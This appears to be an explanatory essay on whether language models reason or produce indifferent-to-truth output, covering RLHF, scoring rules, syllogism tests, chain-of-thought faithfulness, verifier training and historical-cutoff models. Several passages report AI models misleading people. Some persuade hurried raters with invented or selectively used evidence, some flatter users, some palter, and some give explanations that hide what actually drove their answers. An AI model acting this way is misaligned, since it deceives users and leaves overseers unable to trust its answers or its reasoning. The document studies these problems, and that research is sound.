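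In these tests, "false" means false by present-day standards, which current training texts mostly share. If the same explanation holds, a chatbot trained on the medical literature of 1950 would hesitate to confirm that a user believed bacteria cause ulcers.

### What approval rewards

That habit of correcting users probably comes partly from post-training, since developers want chatbots to correct misinformation. But post-training can also encourage false claims. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's approval, so a wrong answer that convinces the raters gets as much reward as a right one.

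Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models that are small and old by today's standards. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Some questions were about long passages they hadn't read in full, and others asked for computer programs. After training on feedback, the models were no better at the tasks but were better at convincing the judges. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. Some of the trained models' answers contained invented evidence or used evidence selectively, and some of their programs were harder to read and therefore to check.

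Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. The result came from rewarding them for the approval of raters who were short of time, and it may not hold for raters with more time or better tools. A related problem appeared in a widely used product, GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter users and endorse their doubtful ideas. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept such behavior in check.

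Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure Frankfurt's indifference directly in *Machine Bullshit*. For each claim they estimated p, the probability that the model itself gives to the claim when it answers a multiple-choice question. They then recorded whether the model told a user that the claim was true (y = 1) or not (y = 0), and computed

$$\text{Bullshit Index} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where r is the correlation between the two. Suppose a shopping assistant gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 to four products having a feature that the customer wants. If it tells her yes, yes, no, no, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it says no, no, yes, yes, the correlation is −1 and the index is again 0. This assistant is a consistent liar, and its claims still depend on what it takes to be true. If it says yes, no, yes, no, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1. (The numbers are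 made up.)

The index captures Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit well, but it can't score an assistant that says yes about every product, even though such an assistant would be indifferent to the truth. The correlation is undefined when the answer, y, never changes.

Training on user approval raised the index in their experiments, meaning that what the models told users depended less on the models' own estimates. The researchers also wrote 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of AI assistant and looked for particular forms of bullshit. Chain-of-thought reasoning increased some of these forms, including paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true.

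These results support the bullshit charge better than anything about next-word prediction does. They also suggest that bullshitting is a matter of degree, because the index varied with training. But the index depends on an accurate estimate of what the model believes, and Cooney's experiments with lie detectors give reason to be cautious about such estimates. The index also compares claims with the model's own estimates, not with the facts, so a model that wrongly gave a high probability to acid causing ulcers and told every patient so would not be bullshitting by this measure.

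### Why grading rewards guessing

Benchmarks create another incentive besides raters' approval. Developers use them to compare models, and most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues, who asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, point out that guessing is the best policy under these rules. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is about 0.003, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nearly all of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for that answer.

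They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows how the best policy changes for a model that is 60% or 80% likely to be right.

| Stated threshold t | Points lost for an error | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
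|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

With a threshold of 75%, the first model should say that it doesn't know and the second should answer. With no penalty, both should always answer, and so should a model with almost no idea.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. In a post accompanying the paper, OpenAI reported results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Under the usual scoring, which counts only correct answers, o4-mini leads by two points. If each error also loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

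Newer models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, reports a hallucination rate. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is roughly the share where it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Rates quoted from it in 2026 were 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Capable models therefore don't all have to guess equally often, although Kalai and Vempala's lower bound still applies to calibrated models that never decline.

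A high rate doesn't necessarily mean many errors, because it leaves out the questions that a model gets right. A model that answered 90 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on half the rest would have a rate of 50% but make 5 errors. One that answered 20 correctly and had a rate of 28% would make about 22.

Better grading makes a model's confidence matter, but it doesn't help the model detect when that confidence is misplaced. Suppose the model trained on pre-1980 medical texts assigned a 97% probability to acid being the cause of ulcers. Even with a threshold of 90%, where a wrong answer loses nine points, its expected score by its own estimate would be 0.97 − 0.03 × 9, or 0.70. It should therefore answer, although an examiner today would mark the answer wrong.

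## The form of an argument and its validity

A doctor in 1950 might have argued: "Every ulcer comes from too much acid. This sailor has an ulcer. So his ulcer comes from too much acid." An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. This one is valid, although its first premise is false. The conclusion would still follow if we replaced ulcers, acid and sailors with anything else, because the argument's pattern alone makes it valid. Logicians call that pattern logical form, which is different from discourse structure. A model that had learned logical form would draw only conclusions that follow from their premises, while one that had learned only discourse structure would write "so" in the usual place whether or not anything followed.

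### Four claims about reasoning

People who say that a model can reason may mean that it writes fluent arguments, that it reaches right answers, that the steps it writes are valid, or that it reaches its answers because of those steps. Some of these can be true without the others. For example, a student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, from the step she wrote, but that step is invalid. Another student remembers that 16/64 is 1/4 and afterwards writes out a valid division of the numerator and denominator by 16, which played no part in how he got his answer.

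| Claim | What would support it | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes fluent arguments | Readers find them as clear as a person's | |
| It reaches right answers | High scores on new problems | High scores on problems that may be in its training data |
| Its steps are valid | A check of every step | A right final answer |
| It answers because of its steps | Changing a step changes the answer to match | Valid steps followed by a right answer |

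To find out whether steps cause answers, researchers have to change the steps. Suppose a model writes "7 × 8 = 56, and 56 + 4 = 60". If a researcher changes 56 to 54 and the model then answers 58, it used that step. If it still answers 60, it either corrected the mistake without mentioning it or never used the step. Similar activations in two models wouldn't show whether the steps cause the answers, since Usama and Chang also found them on problems the models got wrong.

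### A syllogism in four versions

A syllogism is a short argument with two premises and a conclusion, usually about which things belong to which groups. Its conclusion can be believable or not, whether or not the argument is valid, so there are four versions to test. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of each:

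| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

The whale argument is valid because whales would have to walk if all mammals did. The rose argument is invalid even though its premises and conclusion are true, because the premises allow roses to be something else that needs water. The mouse argument confirms this, since it has the same pattern but leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

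People often accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion, or reject a valid one because they don't, which psychologists call belief bias. A model that judged arguments only by what people say about animals and plants would have an extreme form of this bias. It would judge the arguments about robins and mice correctly but get the ones about whales and roses wrong.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured this bias in ten open models with syllogisms about labradors, dogs, canines and similar groups. The table shows how often two of the models judged an argument correctly when they answered immediately and when they wrote out their reasoning first.

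| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, at once | Qwen2.5-32B, with reasoning | Qwen3-14B, at once | Qwen3-14B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

They summarize the bias as

$$\text{CE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{vb} - A_{vu}) + (A_{iu} - A_{ib})\right]$$

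where A is accuracy, v and i stand for valid and invalid, and b and u for believable and unbelievable. When Qwen2.5-32B answered at once, its bias was half of (100.0 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5), or about 35 points. Written reasoning cut this to under 10 points, and cut Qwen3-14B's bias from 21 points to under 2.

The best models of 2025 had almost no belief bias. Poddar and colleagues gave 14 models 160 syllogisms, half of them with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons". Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B each judged about 99% or more correctly, and lost less than two points when validity and believability conflicted. These models can't have relied on common opinion about things with invented names, so they must have learned something about logical form, at least for syllogisms. The test is narrow because there are only 64 possible pairs of premise types, and logic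 textbooks cover them thoroughly.

The bias figures for the weaker models are less trustworthy. Llama 3.2 3B scored 82.0% when validity and believability agreed and 35.2% when they conflicted, a gap of about 47 points. But Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which left the two groups with very different shares of valid arguments. By their totals, 58 of the 78 arguments in the conflicting group are valid, compared with 18 of the 82 in the other. A program that rejected every argument would therefore score 26% on the conflicting group and 78% on the other, a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B recognized only 16% of valid arguments, so most of its apparent bias may come from a general tendency to reject arguments. Bertolazzi and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it compares valid arguments only with other valid ones, and invalid only with invalid.

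They also looked in the models' activations for the source of the bias. Using Marks and Tegmark's method, they took the difference between a model's average activations for arguments it called valid and for those it called invalid, then did the same for statements it called true and false. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The validity direction's similarity to directions for two other distinctions, including harmful versus harmless requests, was between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the truth direction to the activations could make a model call an invalid argument valid. So these models partly confuse validity with truth. But the similarity was in the same range when the models reasoned in writing and showed little bias, so the overlap alone doesn't determine how biased their answers are.

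Another solution is to leave validity to a separate program. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a task at SemEval-2026, a competition in language processing, that used 960 syllogisms spread evenly over the four versions. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a small model, Qwen 3 4B, judged syllogisms poorly and with a strong belief bias. It was more useful for translating each argument into formulas for a logic prover. A prover checks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises, so its result doesn't depend on whether whales walk, and it would also accept the argument about the sailor's ulcer.

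### Training on damaged reasoning

Most reasoning that models write is looser than a syllogism. The models try an approach, check it and go back, using words such as "wait" and "alternatively". In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025; not the Li and colleagues who studied formal style) asked what a model needs from examples of such text. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct math solutions written by another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and separately on damaged versions of those solutions. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems.

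| Training examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions that end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| All words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% |
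| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Training on wrong answers lowered the model's score by only 3.2 points compared with training on correct ones, and randomizing 70% of the digits lowered it by 4.3. Shuffling all the steps lowered it by 10.2 points, which erased the entire benefit of training. Deleting or replacing all the steps left the model worse than it had been before training. The examples with deleted steps still had correct final solutions with explanations, so the model seems to have needed examples of the search that came before the solution.

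Small differences in this table mean little. One of the four sets, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so each problem changes its score by 3.3 points. Removing 20% of words such as "wait" did slightly more harm than removing all of them, which is probably noise.

The paper's subtitle overstates the case in saying that structure matters and content doesn't. A solution with a wrong final answer may still consist mostly of valid steps. Accuracy collapsed when all the digits were random, so some correct content is necessary. Shuffling the steps also damages more than form, because a step may then use a result that only appears later.

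The models trained on shuffled steps learned discourse structure without the logic. Over 92% of their answers began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", even though there was nothing yet to reconsider. Models trained on replaced steps sometimes wrote "Case 2" without a "Case 1". Both used plenty of reasoning vocabulary but solved fewer problems.

The training probably taught the model a way of working that let it use mathematical ability it already had. The model improved even when most of the numbers in its examples were nonsense, which could suggest that it learned only form. But the form of an argument can't supply the right answer to a competition problem.

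Li and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. They let untrained models attempt each problem several times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. With 2 to 16 attempts, these models did about as well as the trained models with one. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved under 10% of a set of olympiad problems even with eight attempts, gained little from the training. The examples seem to have made a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally. The experiment doesn't show how the model became able to find them.

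The structure of a solution also helps predict whether its answer is right. In *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) converted chains of thought into trees, with a new branch wherever the model returned to an earlier step. A classifier then predicted from each tree whether the final answer was right. Half the answers were right, so guessing would score 50%. For DeepSeek-R1, the classifier averaged 77%, while one that used only the text's length averaged 72%. This is a correlation, and hard problems may cause both excessive branching and wrong answers. The classifier was also wrong nearly a quarter of the time, so a well-structured solution is far from certain to be right.

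### Invalid, meaningless and unused steps

Several experiments have tested whether writing out reasoning steps helps models even when the steps are invalid. In 2022 Boshi Wang and colleagues gave models worked examples with invalid reasoning, and the models kept at least 80% of the performance they had with valid examples. Having relevant steps in the right order mattered more than having valid ones, and Li and colleagues later found much the same. In 2025 Subbarao Kambhampati's research group trained small models to find paths through mazes, using examples that included a record of a search before each solution. Models did about as well when each record was unrelated to its maze.

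The steps can help even if they contain no words. In 2024 Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers to write a row of dots before an answer. With the dots, the models solved two artificial problems that they couldn't solve when they answered immediately. A dot has no content, but each one gives the network another round of computation, and later positions can use the results. The models needed special training to learn this, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary chatbots use their words in the same way. But it does show that a chain of thought can improve an answer without being the reasoning that led to it.

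A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes what led to the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 with multiple-choice questions, arranging the examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations gave reasons for (A) and almost never mentioned the pattern. Anthropic found a similar problem in reasoning models in 2025. When a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

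Belief bias can produce the same kind of rationalization. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) told models to reason step by step and to ignore whether statements were plausible. The models often kept their bias and justified it with logical-looking reasons, such as the fact that birds aren't cats. However, Bertolazzi and colleagues found that written reasoning removed most of the bias, so the result probably depends on the model and the prompt.

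A model can also write a correct step and then fail to use it. *DERELAB* (2026) tests models on reasoning in which new evidence can overturn an earlier conclusion. Most models could correctly label new evidence as weakening a conclusion but didn't change their answer. GPT-5.1 changed from yes to no in only 3.5% of the cases that called for it, while Gemma-4-12B had only a small bias. The order of the questions affected the results, so the format may explain part of the problem. A doctor who trusted Palmer's negative study would have needed to make this kind of revision after learning about his stain.

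Written reasoning sometimes affects a model's answer, though. When Nguyen and Salim forbade models to fact-check, the models gave many more correct answers about users' beliefs. The two models in Bertolazzi and colleagues' study accepted about 93% of the valid but unbelievable arguments when they wrote out their reasoning, compared with 61% when they didn't. But neither experiment changed individual steps, so we can't tell which steps the answers depended on.

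### What a verifier checks

Training with a verifier, unlike text prediction, rewards right answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this training uses checkers, program tests or other tools, instead of people or a model of their preferences, to score the model's answers.

A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the verifier gives each a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer's advantage is

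$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If two of eight answers are right, r̄ is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore depends on the model getting at least an occasional right answer.

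A verifier adds a check on the answer, which the pretraining loss lacks. In the made-up corpus where 97 sentences blame acid for ulcers and 3 blame infection, a model trained only on prediction favors acid. If it is then trained with a verifier that accepts only "infection", the 97 sentences no longer matter, as long as the model sometimes answers "infection". But the verifier has to have the right answer. In mathematics and programming, a calculation or a program's tests can provide it. For ulcers in 1979, the verifier would have been an answer key written by doctors, and it would have rewarded "acid".

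The verifier usually checks only the final answer, so the student who crossed out the sixes in 16/64 would get the full reward. Over many problems she would get less, because her method fails on most other fractions. Rewarding correct answers therefore favors valid methods only to the extent that invalid ones fail on the training problems. A proof checker is stricter because it examines every step, so it is useful for checking the new mathematical results that models have produced.

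Verifiers also make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between rejecting correct answers and accepting incorrect ones. For example, a crude checker that expects "1/2" might reject "0.5". Many questions have no objective check, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* concludes that verifiers can't replace human judgment for these.

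### Gains from random rewards

Training can improve certain models' accuracy at math even when rewards are assigned at random instead of by a verifier that checks the answers, though only certain models improve this way. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each kind of reward. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 math problems, correct rewards raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points and random rewards by 21.4. Nearly three quarters of the improvement was therefore possible without any information about which answers were right.

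Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that random rewards strengthen useful habits. Qwen models often reason by writing code, and Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers with code rose from about 65% to over 90% under such rewards. Accuracy rose along with it. *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. According to the paper, clipping tends to strengthen behavior that was already common.

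Others suspect that the models had memorized the test answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems in the training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards activate memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that its own training data was contaminated, and argues that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make the more basic objection that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least exceed what a better prompt alone achieves.

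*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) tested an open model, OLMo-2 7B, on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorized test answers couldn't explain any gains. It used copies of the model saved at different points in training. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised this by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards by only 4.3.

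Random rewards became more effective early in mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected text. At one point they raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%, though four of the eight runs produced most of this gain. The effect was unstable across twelve copies of the model from mid-training, ranging from an average loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points on average.

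Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about correctness, since training would go exactly the same way with a different answer key. Any improvement must therefore come from what is already in the model and the prompt. In one experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, and the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The best run overstates the gain, though, because picking it requires the answer key that random rewards are supposed to leave out.

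The results also depend on the model's stage of training. The researchers trained the copies from the end of pretraining and from early mid-training on identical answers with identical random rewards. The later copy gained 4.5 points on average with one set of answers, compared with 0.6 for the earlier copy, and 13.7 compared with 2.9 with another set. Training on worked solutions with the numbers masked also helped later copies most, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that random digits did little harm.

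The correctness signal still matters, since at the end of pretraining it added about 75 points more than random rewards did. But an improvement after training with a verifier doesn't show how much the model learned from the verifier. To separate what the model learned from existing abilities that training elicited, researchers need to compare the improvement with the one from training on random rewards.

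### A theory change with the names hidden

A model can argue well about a famous scientific dispute simply because it has read how the dispute ended. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested this by hiding the names. A 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI had to pick which of two rival accounts reinterpreted the existing theory, so guessing would score 50%. Einstein's relativity, for example, did away with the aether, an undetected medium for light that Lorentz had kept. The model saw three historical disputes and two invented ones, twelve times each. The researchers left the names visible in one condition, and in another they renamed every term but kept the statistics on how well each account fitted the data. In the last, they also removed the statistics.

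| Dispute | Names shown | Names hidden | Names and statistics hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented disputes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

With the names hidden, the model did no better than chance overall. The paper concludes that on these disputes the model behaved as if it were recalling the outcome, not judging the theories. The exception, relativity, fits this explanation because anyone who has studied physics can recognize the factor (1 − v²)^(−1/2), whatever the variables are called. Excluding relativity, the scores in the table work out to 83% with names and 35% with names hidden.

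The model couldn't have read how the invented disputes ended, but its accuracy on them also fell, from 83% to 25%. The names must have helped in some way other than letting the model recall the outcome, perhaps by indicating what kind of thing each quantity was. Physicists might also struggle with a theory in which every term had a meaningless label, so a fair test would include physicists.

The sample is also very small. The 60 trials in each condition repeat only five disputes, and the paper doesn't claim that the result holds for other disputes. The model is also much weaker than the best current ones.

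### Judging competence from written steps

Suppose a pupil gets fifty new sums right, but her working makes no sense. Her teacher would conclude that she has some method of adding other than the one on the page. If another pupil hands in one perfect proof, the teacher might suspect he copied it, and would ask him to prove something similar. In both cases, the teacher learns more from new problems than from the written steps.

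A model could produce a fluent and valid solution from memory, or by justifying an answer it reached in some other way. A flawed solution doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because its computation can be better than the text it writes. A model is competent at a kind of reasoning if it keeps getting problems right when their names, numbers and believability change. By that standard, the best models of 2025 were competent at syllogisms, and OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter model wasn't competent at judging theory changes.

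Flawed steps are still a serious problem for anyone who can't check the answer independently, because the steps are their only reason to believe it. Even valid steps give a good reason only if the premises are true. A reader who checked the argument about the sailor's ulcer line by line would find no mistake in the logic, because the mistake is in the premise that every ulcer comes from too much acid.

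## Tests on truths missing from the training text

Comparing a false premise with the training text shows only whether the text contains the same mistake. A stronger test uses claims that the training text lacks or contradicts but that outside evidence can settle. A model trained only on text from before 1980 would pass such a test if it named a bacterium as the main cause of ulcers. If a model passed many such tests, neither consensus nor form alone could explain its success.

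| Kind of claim | What settles it | How a model could succeed without finding the truth itself |
|---|---|---|
| Science discovered after the model's cutoff | Experiments people have since done | Misdated documents, modern post-training, hints in the prompt |
| Future events | Waiting | Copying expert forecasts or market prices |
| New proofs | A proof checker | Finding an old proof that few people knew |

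A model's answers about scientific findings made after its training cutoff can be checked immediately, but testers have to make sure the model doesn't already know those findings. The outcome of a future event can't leak into the training text, but it may take years to arrive. A proof checker is quick and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, though it can settle few questions outside mathematics.

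Even in mathematics, it can be hard to establish that an answer was missing from the training text. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about, which is useful but still retrieval.

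### Models with an old cutoff

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a current model to behave as if it knew nothing after some date doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge. Developers therefore train historical language models from scratch on old text.

Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter language model, on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same design and amount of computation. Comparing the two models can separate the effect of the text from that of the network.

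The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy. Talkie did worse on knowledge questions, and removing the questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved that gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from the mix of subjects and from bad transcription. Every page had to be converted from a scan to text by optical character recognition (OCR) software. In their experiments, models trained on raw OCR output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

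Style can distort comparisons of this sort. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took common-sense questions about timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing and rewrote them in the prose of the 1800s. The accuracy of TypewriterLM, their own model of 7.24 billion parameters with a 1913 cutoff, went from 36.2% to 40.0%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. The rewriting was meant to keep the difficulty the same, so a fair part of any score on these questions seems to depend on familiar wording. (Talkie's score hardly changed.)

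Talkie is better at the form of period writing than at the facts. *Chronologic* (2026) scored models by the probability they assigned to authentic period answers, and talkie's base version did best in every category. On a separate measure of knowledge, the two versions of talkie scored 20.3 and 22.6, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 94.4 for Kimi K3.

### How later text gets in

When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed several of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the corpus with a classifier for anachronistic phrases, but later text can still get in because library catalogs contain wrong dates and old books come with new introductions and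 footnotes.

Luo and colleagues were more careful to keep out text written later. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details, and built the model's vocabulary only from their own corpus of 54 billion tokens. In post-training, they allowed an answer only if its words came from a source document written before 1914, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

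They then measured leakage with 1,744 historical events from 1700 to 2025. They described each event to a model and asked what it was and when it took place. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite marked the answers. In the table, the lower figure in each range includes only answers with correct information and the right year, and the higher figure includes all answers with correct information, whether or not the year was right.

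| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie (post-trained) | 1930 | 34.5–53.3% | 0.0–0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (best version by year) | 1913 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
| GPT-1900 (post-trained) | 1900 | 5.6–13.5% | 0.0–0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0–0.5% | 0.0% |

The low figures in the right-hand column don't rule out leaks, because a leak shows up only if the model can recall what it has read. TimeCapsuleLLM's zero is uninformative, since the model recalls almost nothing from before its cutoff either. If talkie recalled leaked events as easily as earlier ones, its 0.9% would imply that about 1.7% of the later events had got into its corpus. For TypewriterLM the same arithmetic gives about 3%. These estimates are very rough, because leaked events probably appear in the corpus only once or twice and so are harder to recall, while the looser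 marking may count some lucky guesses as correct. Under the stricter marking talkie shows no leaks, although its developers found that it had picked up information about the United Nations.

Two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, occurred because the catalog dated some journals and series by the year they began. A volume from the 1960s could therefore pass as a text from before 1914.

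Dating is harder still for old Chinese books, because the open collections rarely give a year. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a first attempt that assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. A model trained on books dated this way was supposed to know nothing after 1840. But when it was given the Qing reign names up to the one in use that year, its most probable next character was the first character of the following reign's name.

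Liu then had a current language model classify most of the books by date, deleted paragraphs that contained late names, and trained a new model of 983 million parameters. The character that had revealed the leak dropped to 203rd place. But a search for signs of late text that the cleaning hadn't used still found 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924 and at least four books that seem to postdate 1840. None of Liu's tests on the model could detect this residue, so passing such tests is weak evidence that a corpus is clean.

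### What surprise at later events measures

Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprisal, in bits relative to length, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in several historical models, starting shortly before each model's training cutoff, while surprisal stayed fairly flat for a modern model.

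It would be easy to take such a curve as a measure of foresight, with low surprise meaning that a model half expected an event. Liu's experiments suggest a duller reading. His test text was a history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927, which goes through events year by year. For each period he divided his model's surprise by that of Qwen2.5-7B, so that passages hard for any model wouldn't count against his own. This gave 0.958 for events up to 1820 and 1.326 for those after 1840, so the rise was

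$$\frac{1.326}{0.958} \approx 1.38$$

General modern models had ratios of about 1. But the rise began around 1820, twenty years before the intended cutoff. The court chronicles that dominate the later part of the corpus stop in 1820, because officials did not compile the next set until 1856. When Liu added the later chronicles and some other late books to the corpus of a smaller model, the rise shrank from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models' curves separated in the 1820s, where the new chronicles begin. The curve tracks how much of the record of a given year is in the training corpus.

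An event can also score as surprising because its description contains new words. "Television" would add many bits of surprise for a model trained on pre-1931 text, whether or not the model could predict later events. A better test of prediction would pair each later event with an equally well-worded one that didn't happen, such as Roosevelt losing the 1936 election, and compare their probabilities.

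Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, compared real and invented past events in the same way. They trained a model with 318 million parameters on classical Chinese and tested it on 92 events of each kind. Average perplexity was 31.3 for the real events, 74.7 for the invented ones, and 132.8 when a real person did something fictional, as when the poet Su Shi presented the emperor with the art of flying. All three kinds of sentence had the form of a chronicle, so the model had clearly learned more than that form. But phrases from the real events occurred in its corpus. One general's march from Longxi appears 40 times, whereas an invented campaign against the Arab empire never appears. The result therefore shows knowledge of what the chronicles contain, which doesn't extend to events after a training cutoff because the training text has no record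 of them.

### Rediscovering what came next

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The idea is appealing because it removes the answer from the model's training. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* instead disguised the answer in the prompt, which didn't work for relativity.

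So far the successes are much humbler. Levine and colleagues gave their pre-1931 models a modern programming test, with a few example programs in Python in the prompt. They counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts passed. This is a generous rule. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

so a model that gets a problem right 1% of the time will solve it 63% of the time when it has 100 tries. Even so, the historical models did far worse than the modern ones. All their correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example.

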